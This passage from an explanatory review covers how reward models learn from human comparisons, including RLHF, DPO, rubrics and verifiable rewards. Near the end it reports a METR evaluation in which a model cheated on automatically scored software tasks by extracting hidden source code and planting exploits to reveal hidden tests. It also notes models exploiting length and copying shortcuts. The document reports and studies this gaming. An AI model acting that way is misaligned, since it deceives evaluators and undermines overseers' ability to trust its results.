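With about 50 workers in each group, chance alone could easily shift most of these differences by 2 to 4 points. Comparing has a clear advantage only for the circles and the piano notes, which are both tasks of perception with a right answer. Judging a tagline is closer to judging a robot's backflip, and people comparing taglines disagreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of that disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than error. The experiments support the 2017 observation for some kinds of judgement, but not as a general rule.

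Comparing was faster than scoring in every task, but the two versions may have required different numbers of answers. The comparing version presented the same items in pairs, and the task descriptions give the number of items but not the number of pairs. If the ten photographs formed five pairs, each comparison took about 6 seconds and each score took 7, so nearly all the time saved came from giving fewer answers.

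For the piano notes, a single comparison probably took less time than a single score. The researchers later estimated a pitch for every note from the comparisons, which is possible only if a chain of at least nine comparisons connects all ten notes. If all workers saw the same pairs, each comparison took at most about 7 seconds, while each score took 13.

### Why scores don't contain the comparisons

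Comparisons that a program computes from known rewards can't contain more information than those rewards. But people don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting, so their comparisons can contain information that their scores don't.

Suppose one circle fills 30% of its box and another fills 34%. If a worker estimates each area separately with a typical error of 5 points, the difference between the estimates has a typical error of about 7 points, and the worker orders the circles wrongly 29% of the time. Comparing the circles side by side, the same worker might judge the difference with an error of 2 points and would then be wrong 2% of the time, an accuracy that no calculation can recover from the two separate estimates.

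Scores also depend on how a person uses the scale. Some people give high scores to everything, and a person's standards can drift during a session. A comparison avoids both problems because the judge sees the two items together.

Let *s* be the typical error of one score, and *t* the typical error in the difference that a person perceives when comparing two items. If people compared items by scoring each one and subtracting, *t* would be √2 × *s*, about 1.41*s*. The 2015 paper assumed from the experiments that *t* is smaller than *s*, but this doesn't follow from them. In the 2016 journal version, Shah and the same co-authors concluded only that *t* is smaller than 1.41*s*.

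### When comparing gives the smaller error

A comparison can be more accurate than a score and still be less useful, because it shows only the order of the items. Shah and colleagues asked whether comparisons or scores give better estimates of the items' values from the same number of answers. They assumed that errors are normally distributed and that a judge picks whichever item seems better.

With *n* answers spread evenly over *d* items, each item gets *n*/*d* scores. The average squared error of the estimated values is then

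*ds*²/*n*

If the *n* answers are comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, the 2014 theorem puts the average squared error of the best method in the worst case between

0.0008κ × *dt*²/*n* and (5/κ²) × *dt*²/*n*

where κ = *q*(1 − *q*), and *q* is the probability that the judge picks the better item when the gap is as large as it can be. The theorem requires a large enough *n*.

Because all three expressions contain *d*/*n*, the choice between comparing and scoring depends on the sizes of the errors and the range of the values, but not on the number of items or answers. If comparisons work better in a pilot with ten items, they should also work better with a thousand, as long as the judgements are equally hard.

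But the theorem rarely settles which method to use, because most real tasks fall between its two thresholds. Even in the most favourable case, where *q* is close to 50%, it guarantees that comparing is better only if *s* is at least about nine times *t*, and that scoring is better only if *s* is below about 1.4% of *t*. If the judge gets the easiest pairs right 98% of the time, *s* has to be more than 100 times *t* to guarantee that comparing is better.

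When many items have nearly equal value, a standard large-sample calculation shows that comparing them gives a smaller error than scoring them if *t* is below about 1.13*s*. Subtracting one score from another would give an error of 1.41*s*, so seeing the items together has to remove at least a fifth of that error for comparing to be more accurate. It has to remove more when the gaps in value are larger, because the results of the comparisons become predictable.

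Shah and colleagues recommend measuring both errors on a few items whose true values are known. They also checked the result on three of their tasks by repeatedly drawing five workers from each group and estimating the values from those workers' answers. A rank correlation of 1 in the table means the estimates ordered every pair correctly, and 0 means they got half the pairs wrong.

| Task | Squared error, comparing / scoring | Rank correlation, comparing / scoring |
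|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.358 / 0.350 | 0.277 / 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 / 0.330 | 0.547 / 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 / 0.508 | 0.513 / 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order in all three tasks and better values in two, but the result for city distances is suspicious. A correlation of 0.085 means about 46% of the pairs were in the wrong order, which matches the error rate in the 2014 table but not the 20% in the later one. The later papers may have corrected one table and not the other. Or a few wild guesses may have distorted the averages of five workers without affecting how most individual workers ordered the distances.

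Accuracy also depends on which pairs people compare. In a separate experiment, 140 workers per task compared circles, ages or city distances in one of five patterns. Estimates were best when the pairs included every possible combination and worst when each item was compared only with its neighbours in a chain, because errors add up along the chain. Shah and colleagues conjecture a formula for this effect, which implies that with 30 items a chain needs about ten times as many comparisons as the all-pairs pattern for the same accuracy. Lee and Courtade proved one direction of the conjecture in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*. A chain can still be better for measuring a single gap so large that direct comparisons always give the same answer.

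### Whether people judge by reward or by regret

The 2017 algorithm assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues tested this against the idea that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. If outcomes are certain, the regret of a clip is

*V*(start) − (total reward in the clip + *V*(end))

where *V* is the largest total reward that an agent could still collect from a given situation.

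In the maze from the theory section, the robot loses 1 point with every step until it finds the exit. Two clips start five steps from the exit, and each lasts two steps.

| Clip | *V*(start) | Reward in the clip | *V*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot walks towards the exit | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Robot walks away from the exit | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The total rewards are equal, so a judge who compares rewards has no preference, while one who compares regret prefers the robot that walks towards the exit. If the log-odds of choosing that robot equal the difference in regret, the second judge chooses it 98% of the time.

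When outcomes depend on luck, regret measures the quality of the decision instead of the result. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, and its regret is the same whether the ticket wins or loses. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on the instructions. Their study didn't test this because its outcomes didn't depend on luck.

In the study, a delivery van moved around a 10-by-10 map. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Workers learned these amounts, drove the van themselves on practice maps, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing workers who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

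Regret predicted the preferences better. On held-out answers, its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer that the worker actually gave, so even regret leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

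The researchers had taught the workers the reward function, so the results show how people apply newly learned values on a small map. People who judge a backflip have no such list of values and may not know what the best possible behaviour would look like.

### Learning from people under the wrong model

Knox and colleagues then fitted reward functions to the 1,812 answers under each model and computed the best policy for each reward function. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. With about 180 or more answers, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although those from the regret model were usually slightly better. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often.

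The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons just to improve the total-reward model's results in this test. Without that batch, the model produced policies worse than random driving. The researchers also had to compensate for a constant in the reward that comparisons of equally long clips can't determine, because the model otherwise failed catastrophically on maps like this one, where an attempt can end early.

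What does the 2017 method learn if people judge by regret? It takes their answers to be about total reward, so it gives each step a learned reward equal to minus the regret of that step:

reward + *V*(next situation) − *V*(current situation)

This is potential shaping with *V* as the potential. Shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, so apart from the undetermined constant, the mistake can be harmless. In the maze, each step towards the exit would get a learned reward of 0 and each step away would get −2. That is easier to learn from than a reward of −1 for every step.

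The mistake can cause harm if the environment changes. In the 2017 algorithm, the learned reward depends on the observation and the action, but not on where the action leads. Suppose someone later blocks the corridor to the exit. A reward network that doesn't recognise the barrier still gives 0 for "walk towards the exit" and less for everything else, so the robot could push against the barrier forever. The original reward of −1 per step would make it look for another route.

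Fitting the regret model is also harder. To compute a clip's regret, a program has to find the best possible behaviour under the current learned reward, which changes with every update. Knox and colleagues avoided repeating this calculation by preparing a set of policies beforehand and using the best of them as an approximation. Their reward was a weighted sum of a few features, and they left the use of neural networks to future work.

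### Close calls and hidden differences

People may also fail to see what separates two clips. Xing models this by multiplying the difference in reward, Δ, by an attention factor β:

log-odds of preferring A to B = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference the judge would find after careful thought, and η is a tendency to pick one option regardless of its merits, for example because it is on the left or has a familiar format.

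The idea comes from the economics of rational inattention. Checking an answer takes effort, so a sensible person checks only as much as seems worthwhile. If each unit of information takes effort *c*, the best strategy gives log-odds in which β = 1/*c*. This derivation covers only some situations, and Xing presents it as motivation for the formula above, not as a proof.

Halving β quadruples the number of labels needed, and a nearly even split can have two very different causes:

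| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Hidden difference | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |

The Bradley–Terry model scores the two options in each pair as nearly equal. More labels of the same kind would only confirm the 55%, because the labels depend on the product of attention and difference. A bias could produce the same share even if A were worse, for instance by 1 point at full attention with a bias of 1.2 in A's favour.

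This matters most when the fault in an answer is serious but hard to notice. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is an extreme case. Xing recommends being especially suspicious of even splits on comparisons that matter for safety.

### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is worth 2 points, B 1 and C 0. To illustrate, suppose these are clips of a robot. The same camera filmed B and C, so the difference between them is easy to see. Another camera filmed A from an awkward angle, so judges find it hard to compare A with either B or C.

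| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Majority | Prediction after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% for A | 47% for A |
| A or C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% for A | 63% for A |
| B or C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% for B | 65% for B |

If people judge each pair 100 times, A wins about 110 comparisons, B wins 118 and C wins 72. B has the most wins, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks it first. The fitted scores are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. An agent trained on these scores would prefer B, although A is better and most judges preferred it to B.

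The percentages follow the same pattern as in the earlier example of a von Neumann winner, but there the question was which option should count as the best. Here A is the best, but the fitted scores don't show this because B could get wins over C more easily.

Filming all three clips with the same camera would correct the ranking, because attention would then be equal for every pair, which only rescales the scores. Collecting more labels would not help, since the fit would converge to the same scores. One can sometimes detect the problem from the answers alone, because they violate the transitivity of odds. Here the log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to 1.2, so those for A over C should also be 1.2, but they are only 0.2.

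### Inconsistent votes between chatbots

Xing looked for this inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two chatbots and choose the better one. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 language models. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group of models, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

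The analysis divides the log-odds for these pairs into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a remainder that none can. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. Random variation also creates a remainder, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The simulated remainders averaged 2.5%, and only one in twenty exceeded 3.5%. The probability of a remainder as large as the real one was 0.8%.

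A single score per model doesn't fully explain the votes, but it comes very close. Xing estimates that using scores loses about 0.0013 bits per vote after correcting for random variation, which is negligible for most purposes. The result depends on how the analysis treats ties. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, the probability rises to 6%, and the effect is no longer statistically significant when pairs with few votes are included.

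The remainder was not necessarily caused by inattention, either. The votes combine many visitors and many questions, and a group can be inconsistent even if each member has a consistent ranking. One model may also be better at code and another at poetry, so the result for a pair depends on what visitors asked. Xing says the finding is consistent with the attention model but is not unique evidence for it, and notes that the website chose which models to pair.

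### Response times and strength of preference

Another dataset provides a more direct test because the experimenters knew the true difference in every comparison. Tavares and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of tilted bars and asked which bar was closer to a target angle. For each of the 31,854 comparisons, the dataset includes the choice, the time it took and where the person was looking.

Some people detected the same difference much more reliably than others. In Xing's analysis, the factor that converts the difference into log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For a difference of one level, the least sensitive person would pick the better bar about 61% of the time, and the most sensitive person 94%. Near an even split, 36 labels from the least sensitive person would provide as much information as one from the most sensitive. The factor combines attention, eyesight and effort, so it's impossible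 to tell from the data how much of this variation is due to attention.

On average, a choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. Repeating the same comparison would provide more information about the size of the difference, but it could only measure that difference multiplied by the person's sensitivity.

How long people took carried information about the size of the difference. They needed 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times provided 0.035 bits per comparison, so measuring a difference well takes many of them. However, a website that collects comparisons can record them with almost no effort and without asking the judge anything more.

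Xing suggests that response times could help distinguish a close call from a hidden difference. The bars don't test this, because their differences were small or large but never hidden. A judge who misses a subtle mistake in a fluent answer might decide as quickly as one who finds the choice easy. Xing also points out that difficulty itself affects response time, and that judging angles differs from judging preferences.

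People were also more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer. Each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as for a full level of real difference. Looking longer may make people favour a bar, but people may also look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

A judge could instead state how strong a preference is. Shah and colleagues include this case in their theory, modeling the statement as a numerical report of the difference between two items, with a normally distributed error. If a simple choice is subject to the same error, a choice between two equal items carries 64% as much information about the difference as the report does. When the true difference is twice the typical error, the choice carries only 13% as much. Asking judges how strong their preferences are would therefore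 help most with pairs where the better item is already fairly obvious.

Statements of how much better one option is would also answer questions that consistent choices leave open. A judge who calls a full flip slightly better than a half-turn, and a half-turn much better than a fall, has given the robot a reason not to risk a fall by attempting the full flip. But judges may differ in what they mean by "slightly better" and "much better", just as they differ in how they use a scoring scale. Stated differences may therefore contain more error than choices. A pilot study with known answers could measure the error in both, as Shah and colleagues recommend for comparisons and scores.

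## Comparisons in the training of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers who train such a model on comparisons treat it as a policy whose actions are tokens. The people who judge the texts, usually called labellers, compare whole answers to the same prompt, so they don't have to allow for unequal starting situations, as people comparing short game clips did. The learned reward gives one number to each finished answer and doesn't score the individual tokens.

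The policy's starting point changed even more. The Hopper's policy began with random settings, whereas a language model has already learned to predict text from a very large collection, so it can write sentences, and sometimes a passable summary, before anyone judges its answers. With an untrained network, people would be comparing strings of random tokens. The learned reward usually starts from a pretrained network too, with a new last layer that outputs a number, so it can use what that network has learned about language.

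### Staying close to the starting model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. They subtracted a penalty from the learned reward:

reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln(π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*))

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *r* the learned reward. π is the probability of the answer under the current policy, and ρ is its probability under the starting model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

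Suppose training has made a 75-token summary 100 times as likely as it was under the starting model, which happens if each token becomes about 6% more likely. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so with β = 0.1, the value used for news articles, the penalty is 0.46. The researchers scaled the learned reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's answers, so the summary's reward has to be about half a standard deviation higher to offset the penalty.

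The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and keeps them similar to the answers that labellers have judged, where the learned reward is most reliable. In some of the 2019 tasks, it also helped specify what the model should do. When the model had to continue a story in a cheerful style, labellers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

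### GPT-2 and the copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues collected each label by showing a person four answers and asking for the best one, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more answers. For continuing stories, 5,000 such labels were enough for labellers to prefer the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its vividly descriptive ones 86% of the time. Using 20,000 labels made no clear difference.

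The cheerful stories also provide a rare direct comparison between human labels and a reward computed by a program. The researchers trained another model on the output of a classifier that had learned to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the model trained on human labels in 77% of cases. Because the classifier had learned from reviews, a program built for stories might have done better.

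Summarising was harder. The researchers collected 60,000 labels each for Reddit posts and news articles, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for the posts and 98% for the articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to those written by people, by 96% to 4% for the posts and 84% to 16% for the articles. The researchers disagreed, writing in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

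The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true, and a labeller can check for copying much faster than for accuracy. The researchers found that 26 of 30 post summaries and 29 of 30 article summaries from the model trained on comparisons were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. So the labels did favour accuracy, but they also reflected the use of copying as a shortcut for judging it, which the researchers hadn't wanted.

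Labellers and researchers also often chose different answers. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. OpenAI concluded that comparing two summaries often requires weighing different kinds of fault, and suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary instead.

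Collecting labels while the model trained made label quality harder to control. Labelers had to return their labels within about 30 minutes, and poor work often went unnoticed until the run was over. The researchers decided that in future they would alternate between collecting a large batch of labels and training the model, which still lets people judge the model's newer behaviour.

A programming error showed how much a learned reward conveys about bad answers as well as good ones. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Because the instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

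### From summaries to general instructions

In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to the Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using larger models and collecting labels in batches. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers. Labellers now chose between two summaries at a time and agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

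A model of 1.3 billion parameters, trained with 64,832 comparisons, wrote summaries that people preferred to those by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The researchers also trained against ROUGE, a standard program that scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one, and people found the results worse than those from the learned reward. The researchers changed the model, the size of the batches and the supervision of labellers together, so the improvement over 2019 can't be credited to any one of them.

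*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from one task to whatever customers asked for, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 training prompts. The prompt now stated the task ("write a short story about..."), and the rankings showed what makes a good answer to almost any request.

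A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. All the prompts together give between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but these are far from independent. If a labeller ranks A over B over C over D, the three neighbouring pairs determine the other three. A labeller who misreads A can get all three comparisons involving A wrong. A ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could carry.

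When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs of answers together, the reward model trained on each answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data and overfitted. They fixed this by processing all pairs from a prompt together and dividing their total loss by the number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four.

The trained reward model predicted its labellers' choices 72% of the time, and 70% of the time for labellers whose answers it hadn't trained on. Two labellers agreed with each other about as often (73%). A perfect predictor could do better than that, because it would add no errors of its own to the labeller's.

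The labels also fixed a priority that the researchers didn't fully share. During training, labellers put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those. With a written reward, researchers could change a weight and train again. But a ranking doesn't record how much each consideration contributed to it, so they can't simply reweight the old labels.

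### Why text took more labels than the backflip

| Task | What one label is | Labels | Most bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip, 2017 | Choice between two clips | 900 | 1 |
| Story style, 2019 | Best of four continuations | 5,000 | 2 |
| Summaries, 2019 | Best of four summaries | 60,000 | 2 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Choice between two summaries | 64,832 | 1 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranking of four to nine answers | 33,207 | 4.6 to 18.5 |

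The reward for the backflip has to work for only one movement of one simulated body, always in the same surroundings. A reward for summaries has to work for posts about dating, money or illness, and a reward for InstructGPT has to work for stories, translations and questions about code. Text can also have subtle faults, such as two swapped names in an otherwise good summary.

Labels on text are noisier too. If all pairs are equally hard and labellers err independently, 73% agreement means that each labeller is right about 84% of the time and a label carries at most 0.36 bits. That is half of the 0.71 bits calculated earlier for a judge who is wrong 5% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be due to differences in taste, which more labels would not remove.

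These reasons explain the direction of the change, but the counts don't measure how hard each task is to specify. The unit differs between rows. The backflip's judges were researchers who knew the algorithm, while the text labellers were mostly contractors. Each count also shows how much a team collected, which may be more than it needed. In 2019, labellers preferred Reddit summaries from the model trained on 60,000 labels to those from the model trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The difference is probably due to chance, since there was only one training run for each number of labels, but it gives no sign that the extra 30,000 labels helped.

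The number of labels also leaves out what the policy learned in pretraining. GPT-2 could already write cheerful stories, so it needed the 5,000 labels only to select that style. Without pretraining, the policy would have had to learn English from the same labels.

### Direct preference optimisation

The procedure described so far trains two networks, a reward model and a policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy can take over the reward model's part. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a learned reward with a penalty. For answers to a prompt, it is

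π(*y*|*x*) = ρ(*y*|*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln(π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)) + β ln *Z*(*x*)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both, so it cancels:

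P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−*g*), where *g* = β ln(π(A|*x*) / ρ(A|*x*)) − β ln(π(B|*x*) / ρ(B|*x*))

Everything in this formula is a probability that a language model can compute. DPO adjusts the policy to make these predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, using the same cross-entropy loss as before. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

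Suppose β is 0.5, and the policy has become twice as likely as the starting model to write A and half as likely to write B. The gap *g* is 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.69, which implies a 67% probability that a labeller will prefer A. If the labeller does choose A, the loss is 0.41, and the update makes A a little more likely relative to B. The update is larger when the implied probability of the labeller's choice is lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

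The constant β determines how far a given preference moves the policy. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the reward gap between them is 1. To match that gap, the policy's odds of writing A instead of B have to grow by a factor of e², or about 7, if β = 0.5, and by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, if β = 0.1.

DPO learns from the same pairs as the older procedure, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it fits inattentive or cyclic judgments no better. With both methods, one can add any number that depends only on the prompt to the rewards of all its answers without changing how well the rewards fit the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the best policy either. Unlike the troublesome constant in the maze, which was added at every step, this number is added once per answer, so it can't make long answers more attractive than short ones.

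Reward modelling and DPO use preference labels differently. A reward model can score new answers that nobody has judged, and the policy can train on millions of them. DPO updates the policy only on the pairs in its data, which usually come from the starting model or another model. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the standard reinforcement learning method at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. Both methods learned from preferences on the same tasks, so the tests provide evidence about the algorithms but not about whether comparisons were the right kind of data.

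### Checks, rubrics and AI judges

For some tasks, a program can judge a language model's answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives three examples: running code on a set of tests, matching a mathematical result against the known answer, and checking that a text has the required format. Training a model with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. People still specify the task, but by writing tests and answer keys, and this training needs neither comparisons nor a reward model. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a paper on grading essays, credits DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with showing how well such checks can improve reasoning.

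Correctness is seldom a developer's only aim. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a developer may also want to reward style, consistency or a suitable length, and that being able to verify an answer doesn't determine how much each of these should count.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each of which an answer either meets or fails. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

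reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

A rubric for a question about a medicine might give weight 3 to stating the maximum dose, 2 to naming the main side effect and 1 to staying under 200 words. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 4/6, or 0.67. A person or program has to choose these weights, just as OpenAI's researchers chose the 0.3 and the 0.05 for the backflip. The criteria are written in ordinary language, so they can cover things that are hard to put into code. A language model, called an AI judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, so the reward depends heavily on that model's quality.

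A language model can also make the comparisons in place of a human judge. Rafailov and colleagues describe work in which a model labels pairs of answers for properties such as harmlessness, and people supply only written guidance.

Other methods use human comparisons at an earlier stage, to produce the rubrics that a judge follows. According to *C2* (2026), most rubrics come from human annotators or proprietary models, and most methods assume that the rubrics are right. *C2* instead learns to write rubrics from preference pairs, and trains its judge to assess a rubric before following it. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with generated images and other media, produces five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and revises or discards any that don't lead a judge to the labelled choice. This use of comparisons is a weak test of a written specification, because a rubric can lead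 to the right choice for the wrong reason. For example, "prefer the longer text" passes whenever the better text is longer.

*RLBFF* (2025) combines human feedback and verifiable rewards in a different way, by turning the feedback into yes-or-no judgements on stated principles. It does this partly because people disagree about what a 3 on a five-point scale means. It describes the two approaches as the popular ways to train language models with reinforcement learning, so neither had displaced the other by September 2025.

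It is less clear how much developers rely on comparisons today relative to other methods. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports by DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics, AI judges and program-based scores matter in large-scale training. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show how much each method is used. The same paper describes preference-based reward models as broadly applicable but opaque, and verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a program can check. Program checks have therefore replaced comparisons most completely in mathematics and coding, while training for open-ended writing uses a mixture of methods.

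### The information in a pass-or-fail check

A pass-or-fail check and a comparison of two answers both have two possible results, so each provides at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) notes that a check reaches this maximum only if the model passes half the time. If the model nearly always fails, another failure provides little information.

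Many training methods also compare a group of the model's answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If every answer passes or every answer fails, all the differences are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The last column below assumes independent answers in groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

| Model's success rate | Most bits per check | Groups of 16 with both passes and failures |
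|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% |

A comparison can still be informative when both answers fail. A mathematician can see that one failed proof is nearly right and the other is hopeless, while a correctness check gives both a 0. But the check uses a fixed standard, whereas a comparison can't show whether the better of two proofs is correct.

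Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this kind of counting to whole training runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times each in every one of 10,400 steps, which makes 5.3 million pass-or-fail results and at most 5.3 million bits. The upper limit for the InstructGPT rankings is between about 150,000 and 610,000 bits. But all the information the checks provide about the task is already in the answer key, so the larger total doesn't mean they provide more information about what people want. If each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a question's key contains 10 bits, and checking 16 attempts can't reveal more than that. From the remaining results, the model learns which of its own attempts work, and these results take computing time rather than human time to produce.

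Such checks provide very little information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token late in pretraining, but less than one bit per 10,000 tokens when the feedback is a single result after a long chain of reasoning. A comparison of two 48-token summaries yields up to one bit from fewer than 100 tokens. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats the success of reinforcement learning as a puzzle. Pretraining explains at least part of this success, since selecting among things a model can already do takes far fewer bits than teaching them.

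An experiment by Thinking Machines fits this explanation. The company trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematical problems, but adjusted only about 3 million added parameters. The model performed as well as one trained by adjusting all its parameters.

Partial credit increases the amount of information a reward can carry. The medicine rubric above has seven possible totals, so its reward carries up to 2.8 bits. These figures are all upper limits, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cautions that a model may not learn all the information a reward could provide.

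### Exploiting a learned reward and a program's score

A learned reward can pick up simple properties such as length. To limit the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but their models still learned to write longer summaries than people had. Differences in length explained about a third of the advantage that the largest model trained on comparisons had over the one trained by imitation. When the researchers corrected for length, preference for the comparison-trained model's summaries over the human ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%.

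Not all of that is exploitation, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. But if labellers choose longer summaries because they contain more, their labels fit a reward for length as well as a reward for coverage, and a reward for length still favours longer summaries when the extra words add nothing. Labellers' preference for agreeable answers could teach a model to flatter in the same way. The penalty for moving away from the starting model offers limited protection, since a pretrained model readily writes long, agreeable or copied text.

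Programs that score answers also have loopholes. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks with automatic scoring. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

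METR summarises performance as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The result depends on how one counts the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

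METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The range still shows how much a score can depend on whether someone looks beyond it. The last row takes the program's verdict at face value, and the first overrules it with a judgement about whether the model did the task as intended. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

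This was an evaluation, so it doesn't show that training checks taught the model to cheat. But a training program that scored answers the same way would have rewarded the exploits. A person comparing two pieces of code might have noticed them, or might have preferred the code that appeared to pass every test, just as the judges of OpenAI's robot hand preferred what looked like a grasp. A designer can close a loophole in a test once someone has found it, but correcting a fault in the labellers' judgement requires new instructions and new labels.

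### What deployed systems can show

People preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. InstructGPT was trained on nearly 13,000 example answers as well as on rankings of answers, so this result reflects both. Ouyang and colleagues also found that adding the rankings improved on training with the examples alone, although the model trained with rankings also required more human work.

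Results from later systems are even harder to interpret. Developers who switch from human comparisons to checking whether answers are correct usually also switch from open-ended writing to mathematics or code, and use a newer model and far more computing power. Better results in mathematics therefore don't show that checks convey a goal better than comparisons do, since the improvement may only reflect that mathematics problems have known answers.

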